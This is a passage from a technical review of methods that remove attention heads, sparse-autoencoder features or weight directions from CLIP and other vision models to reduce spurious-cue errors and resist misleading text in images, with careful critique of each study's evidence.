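Even when the heads' effects on CLIP's scores are additive, removing two heads together can improve accuracy by more or less than the sum of the gains from removing each alone. Suppose CLIP scores the wrong class 0.05 higher than the correct one, and two heads each contribute 0.03 to that gap. Removing either head leaves the answer wrong, but removing both corrects it. If the gap is only 0.02, removing either head corrects the answer, and removing the other as well gains nothing more.

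Edits to the forward pass also make the effect harder to estimate, because removing a component changes the inputs to later layers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which studies transformers with text prompts, does not assume that the effect of replacing a set of heads equals the sum of their scores, because normalisation and later layers can be nonlinear.

In the retrieval experiment, the gains from removing each of the 63 heads that helped when removed alone sum to about 17 points on the validation set, but removing all the harmful heads together gained only 2.6. Some of the individual gains were probably noise, and removing different heads may have corrected the same captions. The rest of the gap would come from interactions in later layers. Lin and colleagues' results don't show how much each of these contributed.

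COAR's predictions also get worse when the number of removed components differs from the number used for fitting. For ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 with 10% of the filters removed to 0.68 with 15% removed. This matters for COAR-Edit because a weight fitted by removing 5% of ResNet-50's filters describes a filter's effect when about 1,100 others are also missing, while the edit for CelebA removes only 26.

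One could add a term to the regression for every pair of components, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10,296 among 144 heads to about 258 million among 22,720 filters. *ProxySPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter. In an experiment on 96 heads of a language model, it uses 5,000 random subsets to fit the interactions and compares the result with a purely linear fit.

### How easily does a search overfit?

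A search that tries many removals on a few images will find some that appear to help only by luck. Consider a validation set with 56 images in the worst group, which is the number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set. Suppose removing any one of 64 heads changes the model's prediction on eight of these images, and each change is equally likely to be a correction or a new error. Each head then has a 3.5% chance of producing at least seven corrections. If the heads behave independently, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 64 does this well. Removing that head would seem to raise worst-group accuracy by 11 points or more, although its true effect is zero.

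That apparent gain is as large as many of the real gains reported for removing heads from CLIP. A result on the images used for the search is therefore almost no evidence of a real gain. The number of heads to remove should also be chosen using images that are not in the final test.

COAR-Edit has the same problem, with far more candidates. With ten target and ten reference images, about 210 of 22,720 filters would have a τ below roughly −2.6 by chance, even if no filter's effect differed between the two sets. Shah and colleagues removed the same number of filters on Waterbirds. A low τ is weak evidence about any single filter, so the evidence for the edit has to come from the edited model's accuracy on the test set.

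For every ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 misclassified, they also found a few filters whose removal corrected the prediction, with a median loss of only 0.2% in overall accuracy. In one case, removing three filters changed the prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". Correcting a handful of images this way is weak evidence that the removed filters encode a cue that affects other images.

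In Lin and colleagues' sweep, the joint gain was 2.6 points on the validation set and 1.5 on the test set, so some of the validation gain was probably overfitting. Similarly, in their genetic search, the score on the search images kept rising during the last 30% of the generations, while performance on test data levelled off.

Overfitting was otherwise mild in their experiments. With 100 image-text pairs, the genetic search raised Chinese-CLIP's mean recall on the whole COCO-CN collection from 41.7% to 45.1%, and with 1,000 pairs it reached 46.0%. But every pair provided evidence about mean recall, whereas only images in the rare group provide direct evidence about worst-group accuracy, and a validation set of 1,000 images may contain very few of them.

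A search can also overfit to the type of image it uses. Lin and colleagues chose which heads to edit in the English ViT-B using ordinary photographs, then tested the edited model on ReCoS, a retrieval benchmark with several kinds of images. With the genetic search, the share of captions for which the correct image ranked first rose from 74.8% to 77.4% on natural images. It fell from 17.1% to 14.6% on pictures of program code, calculations and Chinese text, a loss that testing on more held-out photographs would not have revealed.

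## Does removing heads protect against misleading text in images?

In an example from OpenAI, reproduced by the news site The Decoder, CLIP classifies an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod. Goh (2021) described this weakness in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, and researchers call its deliberate use a typographic attack. When Azuma and Matsui (2023) added wrong class names to the images of ten datasets in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, the average accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 fell from 61.6% to 34.6%.

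CLIP probably learned from web data to rely on text in images, as with spurious backgrounds. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, examined LAION-2B, the dataset behind many OpenCLIP models. They found that 54.6% of the images contain text and that about 15% of all caption words also appear in the image (30% if near matches count). A model can therefore match many images with their captions just by recognizing the text in them.

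Text is easier to study than a background. A written word has clear edges, so a researcher knows exactly which patches contain it. Researchers can also easily add any word to any photograph and compare the result with the original, as Shah and colleagues did when they tested COAR-Edit on text. With Waterbirds, a constant shift towards one class might have explained an improvement, but such a shift can't explain much of one when the wrong words come from 100 classes. However, an attacker can add words just as easily, so a defence may face examples designed to defeat it.

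### How Dyslexify chooses heads

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first located the layers where information about text appears. They used five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In one version of the dataset, every image has the name of a wrong class written on it at a random position. The team trained two linear probes on the class token at each layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the word.

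The object probe's accuracy rises gradually through the network. The word probe does poorly in the early layers, improves sharply in the second half and exceeds 99% at the last layer in every model. Attention blocks raise the accuracy of both probes, while MLP blocks tend to lower it. A probe shows only that the class token contains the information, so the team looked for the heads that put it there.

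1. Add text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs. For each head, measure how much of the class token's attention to the patches falls on those rows, and add up these shares over all images. In a model with 14 rows of patches, a head that spread its attention evenly would have a share of 14%.
2. Rank the heads by this score and try removing them in order.
3. Keep a head in the removal set if removing it, together with the heads already chosen, raises accuracy on images with misleading text. Otherwise skip it.
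4. Stop when the next removal would bring the total loss on ordinary images to one percentage point, or after ten skips in a row.

This search removes 8 heads from ViT-B and 24 to 29 from each larger model. Hufe and colleagues report that the 29 heads removed from ViT-L are 10.1% of its total, but they count 288 heads, which is 12 per layer. ViT-L usually has 16 per layer, so the share would be 7.6%.

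The edit sets each chosen head's output to zero at the class token only. Later layers run on the changed class token, so the edit affects their outputs as well as the chosen heads' own terms in the final sum. But the heads still write to the patch tokens.

To test whether these heads cause the errors, the team varied how much the class token attended to itself instead of the patches. The more it attended to itself, the less effective the attacks were. This is better evidence than the probe results because the experiment changes what the heads pass on and measures the effect on CLIP's answers.

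### How much accuracy does Dyslexify recover?

The table shows zero-shot accuracy before and after the edit. RTA-100 is a set of 1,000 images of objects with misleading words, and Food-101 is a set of food photographs in 101 classes.

| Model | RTA-100 | ImageNet-100 with added text | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | Ordinary Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 56.3% → 68.3% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 86.0% → 85.0% |
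| ViT-L | 54.4% → 71.0% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 90.5% → 89.3% |
| ViT-H | 53.1% → 68.3% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 92.5% → 92.3% |
| ViT-g | 50.0% → 62.0% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 92.2% → 91.5% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.0% → 72.9% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 93.0% → 92.6% |

On ImageNet-100, the edit recovers between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to the added text. The team chose the heads using digitally added text, but the edit also works on handwritten notes. On Disentangling and PAINT, two sets of photographs with such notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points, though each set has fewer than 200 images. The largest drop in accuracy on ordinary images was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on a dataset of aircraft types.

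Removing heads also helped a medical model built on ViT-L that classifies skin lesions. Adding text to the images lowered its accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing heads raised it to 81.4%. The team repeated the search for this model using images of lesions.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a simpler defence on ImageNet-100, using a text detector to find the words in each image and then blurring them. On images with added text, this beat Dyslexify in all five models, by 11 points in ViT-g, and it changed ordinary accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. However, Dyslexify adds no work for each new image. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) also edits the text in the image rather than the model, so it works even when a user has no access to the model's components.

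### Finding text-reading heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled images because it measures accuracy after each removal. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses heads by scoring what each one encodes, and considers only the last fifth of the layers. An auxiliary network, trained on unlabelled images, splits each head's output into many features. The method uses these features only to decide which heads to mute, whereas some other defences edit sparse autoencoder features directly.

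The first score, the Clarity Score, requires no labels and no added text. For each feature, the team collects the images that activate it most and averages the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors over all pairs of these images. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images look alike. A feature for writing scores low because it responds to product labels, book covers and watermarks, which otherwise have little in common. The method mutes heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer.

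The second, the Text Attribution Score, uses images with text added at a known place. Let a(j) be the attention that the head pays to patch j, and g(j) the amount by which that patch's content supports the feature. The effect of slightly raising the attention score of patch j (before the head turns its scores into weights that sum to one) is

a(j)·(g(j) − b), where b = Σ a(k)·g(k)

This value is positive when the patch supports the feature more than the head's weighted average does. The team sets negative values to zero, averages the results separately over the text patches (T) and the other patches (R), and computes T / (T + R).

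Suppose a head splits its attention evenly between a patch with text and a patch showing a cat. Dyslexify's attention score is 50% whatever the head encodes. If only the text patch supports the feature, with g = 2 against 0 for the cat, then b = 1, T = 0.5 and R = 0, so the new score is 1. If only the cat patch supports it, the new score is 0. This separates heads that pass on the text from heads that only attend to it. The new score doesn't require class labels, but the team used a small synthetic sample to choose the threshold for muting.

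Liu and colleagues mute a head by moving all of the class token's attention in that head onto the class token itself, so the head adds no information from the patches.

### Comparison with Defense-Prefix

Azuma and Matsui's method, Defense-Prefix, leaves the image network unchanged and instead learns a single word vector, which it inserts before the class name in every text description. One training objective rewards the correct class on images with misleading text, and the other keeps predictions on unaltered images close to the original model's. With ViT-B/32, this raised average accuracy on real-world attacks from 46.8% to 64.5% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 points. Because changing only the text vectors produced this gain, CLIP's image vector must still contain much of the evidence about the object despite the misleading text.

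The next table shows Liu and colleagues' results, averaged over five OpenCLIP models. For the last column, an image-editing model added the text to the images, for example as neon signs or engraved plates.

| Method | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | ImageNet-100 with generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
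| Muting by Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| Muting by Text Attribution Score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |

On RTA-100, the new method scores 4 to 5 points higher than Dyslexify. Part of this lead may come from Dyslexify having less data in the re-run, since Hufe and colleagues' own results average 68.5%.

The largest gain, 46.9 points, is for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling, but the comparison between methods on that dataset is less reliable because the percentages correspond to 160 images for the new method and 180 for the two other methods. A related paper by the same group, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), gives figures that fit 180 images for every method. Its version of the method, which uses random directions instead of trained features, averages 78.7% on Disentangling, about 11 points more than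 either of the others. It finds the heads in less than a minute per model. Learning features therefore isn't essential for this purpose.

The abstract of the label-free paper reports a loss of up to 1% in ordinary accuracy, but muting by Clarity Score lowers ViT-bigG/14's ordinary accuracy by 3.3 points. Muting a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text reduces this loss to 0.4 points. However, this variant lowers accuracy on RTA-100 by an average of 2.2 points across the five models.

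### Random heads and scrambled letters

The label-free experiments include the control missing from Locate-Then-Correct. For each model, Liu and colleagues muted 20 random sets of heads, each the same size as the set chosen by Clarity Score and from the same late layers. On images with misleading text, the average change in accuracy from random muting ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model. Muting the chosen heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14. Random muting also reduced ordinary accuracy by 4 to 12 points on average. The choice of heads clearly matters, though some random sets also help a lot.

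Another control tests whether the heads respond to the meaning of the text. The team calculated the Text Attribution Score with scrambled letters and compared the resulting ranking of heads with the ranking from real words. The rank correlation was 0.98 for ViT-B/16 and 0.79 for ViT-H/14, where 1 means an identical order. Scores from scrambled letters were also at least as good as scores from real words at predicting which heads it would help to mute. The heads therefore seem to detect the shapes of writing, whether or not the letters form a word.

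Blank borders and solid rectangles only weakly predicted the effect of muting heads in ViT-H/14, as one would expect if its "text" heads respond specifically to text. In ViT-B/16, they predicted the effect almost as well as text did, so some of the smaller model's "text" heads may respond to anything placed at the edge of a picture.

### What the edited models can no longer read

CLIP's ability to read is useful when the text in an image is relevant. To measure how much of this ability is lost when heads are removed, Hufe and colleagues asked the models to choose, from a short list, the word shown in an image.

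| Model | Before Dyslexify | After Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| ViT-g | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% |

They therefore recommend the edited models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of being able to read text. Liu and colleagues expect their method to have a similar drawback but did not measure it. They acknowledge that muting a fixed set of heads may not protect against unusual writing. Neither team tested its defence against attacks designed to get around it.

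The benefit is also much smaller in larger vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Liu and colleagues removed text-reading heads from the image networks of three model families. Accuracy under attack rose by at most about 2.4 points in Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL and hardly changed in InternVL3.5. In one Gemma model, removing a random set of heads worked about as well on two of the three attack sets. These systems use all the patch tokens instead of a single class token, which probably gives text more ways to influence the answer.

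### Why does removal look cleaner than for backgrounds?

Removing location heads from CLIP lowered its accuracy on CounterAnimal, but removing text heads barely affects ordinary accuracy. One explanation is that a few specialised heads process text and do little else. The probe results are consistent with this, since the word probe improves sharply only after the layers that contain the highest-scoring heads.

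Hufe and colleagues found that one head in layer 6 of ViT-B attends more to the image patches when an image contains text and otherwise attends mostly to the class token. Many of the ordinary photographs that activated it contained watermarks or copyright notices. Removing such a head has little effect on images without text. By contrast, a background head is rarely inactive, because almost every photograph has a background.

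The ablation results show that this specialisation is only partial. In the training-free version of Liu and colleagues' method, muting four heads of ViT-H/14 raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5%, and muting 15 raised it to 76.3%. With 15 heads muted, the model still chose the misleading word for 15.4% of the images. After Dyslexify, the three largest models could still identify more than half of the words in the reading test. Text information must therefore reach the class token through more heads than these methods remove.

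Blocking text in the last layers can apparently work about as well as removing heads from a wider range of layers. The ViT-B head with the highest attention score is in layer 6, outside the late layers that Liu and colleagues search. Yet with their two scores, ViT-B/16 reaches 66.1% and 68.7% on RTA-100, close to the 67.9% they got when they re-ran Dyslexify.

The choice of tests also makes text removal look cleaner. Most ordinary ImageNet or Food-101 images can be classified without reading, so accuracy on them barely falls when the model loses that ability, while accuracy on the word test drops by 12 to 31 points. On CounterAnimal, by contrast, the task may depend on the scenery information that was removed. Hufe and colleagues did not train probes for backgrounds, so their results can't show whether background information is spread across more heads than text.

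## Do learned features or directions work better than whole heads?

Removing a head removes all the information it carries, which can be of several kinds. In ViT-L/14, the output of the head that Yeo and colleagues linked to background errors matches words for both birds, such as "gull", and scenery, such as "bamboo". Suppose the background part of such a head's output lowers the correct bird's score relative to the wrong bird's by 0.05, and the bird part raises it by 0.02. Removing the whole head would raise the correct bird's relative score by 0.03, while removing only the background part would raise it by 0.05.

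Researchers have tried using features or directions as units smaller than whole heads. They get features by training an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split up a layer's activations, and they get directions by splitting up a head's weights, which needs no training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The activation of a layer at one token is a vector x, and a single coordinate of x often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites x as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses these formulas:

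z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

loss = mean squared difference between x̂ and x + λ · mean of |z|

The encoder (first line) computes a strength for every feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and sums the results. The first part of the loss is smaller when the copy of x is more accurate. The second penalises active features, so most entries of z are zero. In Sharma's network, x has 768 entries and z has 8,192. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

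Removing feature j means setting z(j) to zero and decoding the rest. In an invented example with two coordinates, "water" has the direction (1, 0) and "bill" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). An image with two units of water and one of bill has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Removing the water feature leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is the bill's full contribution. Zeroing the first coordinate instead leaves (0, 0.8), which loses part of that contribution. Feature removal only works if the encoder correctly estimates the strengths of both features.

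The decoded vector is also never a perfect copy of x, so passing it on slightly changes the network's computation even when no feature is removed. Sharma therefore compares each removal with a run that encodes and decodes the activation without removing anything.

### Removing background and hair-colour features

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on the residual stream of CLIP ViT-B/32, separately for each layer. They chose the features to remove by comparing images with and without the cue. A feature qualifies if

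mean activation with the cue > mean activation without the cue + τ

The team set all qualifying features in one layer to zero and measured accuracy. It tried thresholds τ between 0.000001 and 1 on validation images and chose the best one for each layer under each of two rules. Under the strict rule, it chose the threshold with the highest overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed rule, it prioritized worst-group accuracy and allowed accuracy in the other groups to drop by up to 4%.

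One test used Waterbirds. The other used CelebA with the usual roles swapped, so that CLIP had to classify the person's gender and blond hair was the spurious cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images for the best autoencoder at each layer, with layers numbered from 0.

| Layer | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.8% | 77.8% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
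| 0 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 79.4% | 82.8% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 78.9% | 83.3% | 24.1% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 80.6% | 23.2% | 27.7% |
| 5 | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.7% | 36.6% |
| 6 | 80.0% | 81.1% | 22.4% | 33.2% |
| 7 | 81.1% | 84.4% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| 8 | 81.1% | 85.6% | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| 9 | 79.4% | 86.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 83.9% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
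| 11 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 22.4% | 23.8% |

Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as backgrounds are easiest to isolate in early layers, before they mix with other information, and that local cues such as hair are easiest to isolate in later layers.

The CelebA gains come from few images. The percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images, so the best gain is six more correct answers under the strict rule and 16 under the relaxed rule. Choosing the best of several autoencoders on the test images also inflates these figures. However, every autoencoder for layers 7 and 8 improved the worst group under both rules, while removing random features never changed the number of correct answers in that group by more than two. Random features are a weak control, because most of the 49,152 features are inactive on any given image.

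On Waterbirds, the strict rule barely improved worst-group accuracy. Its best result was 24.61%, which corresponds to 14 more correct answers in a group of 642. The main results table lists this figure next to an overall accuracy of 71.95%, but the full results show that the two come from different autoencoders. The autoencoder that raised overall accuracy to 71.95% lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

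The relaxed rule did better, gaining 14 points at layer 5, though CLIP still misclassified almost two thirds of the worst group. Autoencoders trained on Waterbirds did no better than general ones, reaching 30.2% at best. Zeroing single coordinates of the residual stream by the same rules left worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds unchanged at every layer. This result favours features over coordinates, but Joseph and colleagues didn't test whole heads.

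The selection rule may explain part of the weak result. In the Waterbirds training set, about 85% of the images with water show a waterbird, compared with under 2% of the images with land. Suppose a feature responds only to bills, with an activation of 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird. Its mean is about 0.85 on water images and 0.02 on land images, so the rule would remove it at any threshold up to about 0.83. The rule can therefore remove features that help identify the bird as well as features that respond to the background. Averaging separately for waterbirds and landbirds first would avoid this.

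The choice of background used to select features may matter too. Joseph and colleagues define the Waterbirds cue as a water background, which would select features that are active over water. The worst group is almost certainly waterbirds on land, where these features should be mostly inactive, so removing them might do little to help.

### Removing features for text

Joseph and colleagues also used the method against misleading text. The selection problem does not arise there, because they compared photographs from ImageNet-100 with copies that had a word added, so features for the objects average out. To catch features that the threshold missed, they added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of one already selected. This gave 495 features in the last layer, about 1% of the total.

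| | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP ViT-B/32 | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Text features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.7 points. Feature removal alone beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point (one or two pictures), although the abstract claims state-of-the-art performance.

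Removing text-reading heads with Dyslexify raised accuracy on RTA-100 by 12 to 17 points, compared with 6 here. This doesn't prove that heads are better to remove than features or directions, because Dyslexify started from different, less accurate models and could remove heads from many layers.

### Choosing features by their connections

A feature's average activation doesn't show whether the classifier uses it. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, select features by their influence instead. They use a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the outputs of that block and all later ones:

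z(l) = φ(W_enc(l)·x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l)·z(k), summed over all layers k up to l

Here x(l) is the input of the MLP block in layer l, ŷ(l) is the predicted output, and φ keeps z sparse. For a given image, the strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is the activation of s multiplied by the rate at which t changes with s. The team keeps only the features and connections that most influence the answer and calls the result a concept circuit.

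To reduce reliance on backgrounds, Chen and colleagues extract one circuit from training images with water and another from images with land. They assume that features found in both circuits identify the bird, and mean-ablate every feature found in only one. If the water circuit contains "feathers" and "waves" and the land circuit contains "feathers" and "bamboo", the edit removes "waves" and "bamboo".

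They tested this on a linear probe trained on CLIP ViT-B/32 image vectors and, for comparison, applied the same procedure to two sparse autoencoders. They also included SpLiCE, which expresses CLIP's final vector as a sum of a few word directions and lets a person delete words such as "forest".

| | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98% | 48% |
| Random active features removed | 100% | 22% |
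| Sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 97% | 56% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| Concept circuit | 95% | 71% |

The 23-point gain for waterbirds on land is the largest in the table. The random control is better than the one Joseph and colleagues used because it removes highly active features. Removing them did serious damage, so the choice of features matters.

But Chen and colleagues report only the two groups with a land background. The concept-circuit edit raised accuracy on waterbirds on land and lowered it on landbirds on land, which a general shift towards predicting "waterbird" could also do. Results for landbirds on water would help to test this explanation, because such a shift would lower accuracy on that group. The plain autoencoder's gain is smaller but harder to explain this way, because both groups improved.

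The assumption about shared features has the same weakness as Joseph and colleagues' rule. Most training images with water show waterbirds, so a feature for webbed feet could appear only in the water circuit and be removed.

These features come from MLP blocks, and Chen and colleagues note that their circuits reflect attention only indirectly. The method therefore removes information before late heads can pass it to the class token, rather than splitting a head's output into smaller parts.

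### When one feature is enough

Chen and colleagues also searched for spurious cues automatically by looking for features that connect strongly to a class but are rarely active together with it. For freight cars, this search found graffiti. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested the effect of removing such a feature.

The team trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of three vision transformers, including CLIP, but tested the removal of spurious cues only on an ordinary one trained with class labels. The test covered seven ImageNet classes with known spurious cues. For each class, the team took one image containing the cue and kept the three features in the last layer that contributed most to the class score. It then worked backwards, keeping the three features in each earlier layer with the strongest influence on those already chosen. The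 influence of feature u on the class score m through a later feature d is approximately

(∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. A person looked through the resulting circuit, identified the feature for the cue, and the team removed that single feature.

To measure reliance on the cue, the team compared class scores for images of the object with those for images of the cue alone, such as graffiti without a freight car. The AUC is the probability that a random image from the first group gets a higher score than a random image from the second. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

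| | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC over the seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

SpuFix, an earlier method by Neuhaus and colleagues, analyses every training image of a class to find and reduce spurious cues. Removing one feature, found from one image, achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement in AUC. AUC is a more convincing measure than accuracy on two Waterbirds groups because adding a constant to a class score doesn't change the AUC, so a threshold shift can't explain the gain.

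The evidence is limited because the seven classes were already known to have strong cues, and the comparison doesn't include random features or whole heads. The results show that a small edit can work well when one feature captures most of a cue that someone can recognise.

Sharma's experiment on aircraft gave a very different result. The classifier, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny, identified 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight features that matched visible parts, such as landing gear or fuselage windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

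| Edit | Average drop in margin | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature set to zero at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature set to zero everywhere | 0.113 | 0% |
| Patch blurred | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Patch and its neighbours blurred | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Random patch and its neighbours blurred | 1.106 | 4.5% |

The margin is the correct class's lead over its closest rival. Blurring the image regions that the features pointed to did far more damage than blurring random regions, so the features did identify regions that matter. But removing a single feature never changed a prediction. Sharma concludes that the classifier uses evidence spread across several features and positions.

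The two results are compatible. An aircraft photograph contains many clues to the aircraft's type, so the others can compensate when one is missing. An image of graffiti without a freight car probably contains little other evidence for "freight car", so removing the graffiti feature has a large effect. The AUC can also change when scores shift too little to flip a prediction. Sharma removed real aircraft parts instead of spurious cues, and only one at a time, so removing a group of background features might still help.

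### Splitting a head's weights with SITH

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, introduced SITH, which divides each head into smaller parts without training an autoencoder. It works on the matrix W by which a head multiplies each token. Singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, writes the effect of W on a token x as

x·W = Σ σ(i) · ⟨x, u(i)⟩ · v(i)

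For each i, the head measures how much of direction u(i) the token contains, multiplies this by the singular value σ(i), and writes the result along direction v(i). In ViT-L/14, every head has 64 of these terms, so the last four layers have 4,096.

SITH then selects terms to remove as follows.

1. Move each v(i) into the space that CLIP's images and texts share.
2. Describe it with five phrases from ConceptNet, a database of more than 1.3 million concepts. The first phrase is the closest match. Each later phrase should match what the earlier ones leave unexplained and also resemble them, so that the five form a coherent description.
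3. Ask a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly the phrases relate to a background or location.
4. Set σ(i) to zero if the rating is 3 or more.

Gentile and colleagues use phrases to describe individual directions within a head. One direction in layer 21 has the phrases "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island", while one in the last layer has five phrases about the colour red. TextSpan instead describes the whole head from its outputs on a set of images. Gentile and colleagues call their method data-free. It needs no labels or Waterbirds images, but it uses CLIP's average output on a large photograph collection to bring the image and text vectors closer together.

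The split doesn't guarantee that bird and background end up in separate terms, because singular vectors are always perpendicular and a head's directions for birds and backgrounds may not be. A term with a large σ(i) may still have little effect, because its effect also depends on the tokens that the head attends to.

### Does SITH beat whole-head removal?

Gentile and colleagues compared SITH with removing whole location heads on Waterbirds, using the same ViT-L/14 for both.

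| | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random singular values removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Location heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

SITH leads by 0.9 points on average and 2.6 points in the worst group. This is the most direct evidence that smaller units work better, but the experiment changed both the size of the units and how they were chosen. A language model rated the singular vectors, while the heads were chosen using TextSpan descriptions. To isolate the effect of size, one could use the same ratings for both and compare removing the flagged directions with removing the entire heads that contain most of them.

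The lead is also small compared with the differences between experiments on whole heads. Gentile and colleagues zeroed the location heads, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues had used mean ablation on a model of the same size, trained on the same data. Gandelsman's team started from almost the same worst-group accuracy, 47.7%, and reached 72.9%, with an average accuracy of 84.2%. Both final figures are better than SITH's. If both teams edited only the final sum, a different decision threshold could account for much of the gap between their results. Across the original experiment and the two re-runs, removing location heads from ViT-L/14 raised worst-group accuracy by 17 to 25 points, a range that includes SITH's gain of 23 points.

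Finer units have therefore not clearly beaten heads in a like-for-like test. SITH does have practical advantages, since it needs no hand labelling and its permanent edit adds no work for each image. But the same approach helped little in another task, where the team removed directions for violence, nudity and other unsafe content. When the query was an unsafe caption, the share of searches that found the matching safe image in the top ten results rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%. When the query was an unsafe image, the share that found the safe caption rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%.

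Waterbirds may also be a poor test of whether units smaller than a head work better, because a two-class task seldom needs the head's other information. If SITH can remove the background and keep the rest, its advantage over removing whole heads should be larger on CounterAnimal, where removing whole location heads lowered accuracy. But Gentile and colleagues tested background removal only on Waterbirds.

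## Does removal work in classifiers trained on biased data?

Most of the CLIP experiments edited a model that had never trained on Waterbirds. When a network trains on data where cue and label nearly always agree, its final layer learns to use the cue because that lowers the training error. The training images also provide little evidence about which parts of the network carry the cue. Only about 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, and the network may have memorized some of these. It would classify the memorized images correctly despite the background, so comparing its correct and wrong predictions on the training images, as Locate-Then-Correct does with CLIP, would reveal less.

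### Removing neurons and refitting the classifier

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, studied a case where only the final layer was trained on biased data. They ran the Waterbirds images through a frozen network trained on other data and removed some of the neurons in its output vector. They then trained a new linear classifier on the remaining neurons, using the biased training set.

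To choose the neurons, the team outlined the bird in every training image with a segmentation program. It then used Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a neuron's activation. If a(p) is the contribution of pixel p, the neuron's score on one image is

score = average of |a(p)| over the bird − average of |a(p)| over the background

The team averaged this score over the training images and kept the neurons with the highest averages. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

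| Input to the linear classifier | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 neurons | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| 100 highest-scoring neurons | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| 300 highest-scoring directions after a random rotation | 81.4% | 55.8% |
| 20 principal components | 81.7% | 51.3% |
| Bird part of an autoencoder | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| 20 principal components of the bird part | 93.9% | 81.7% |
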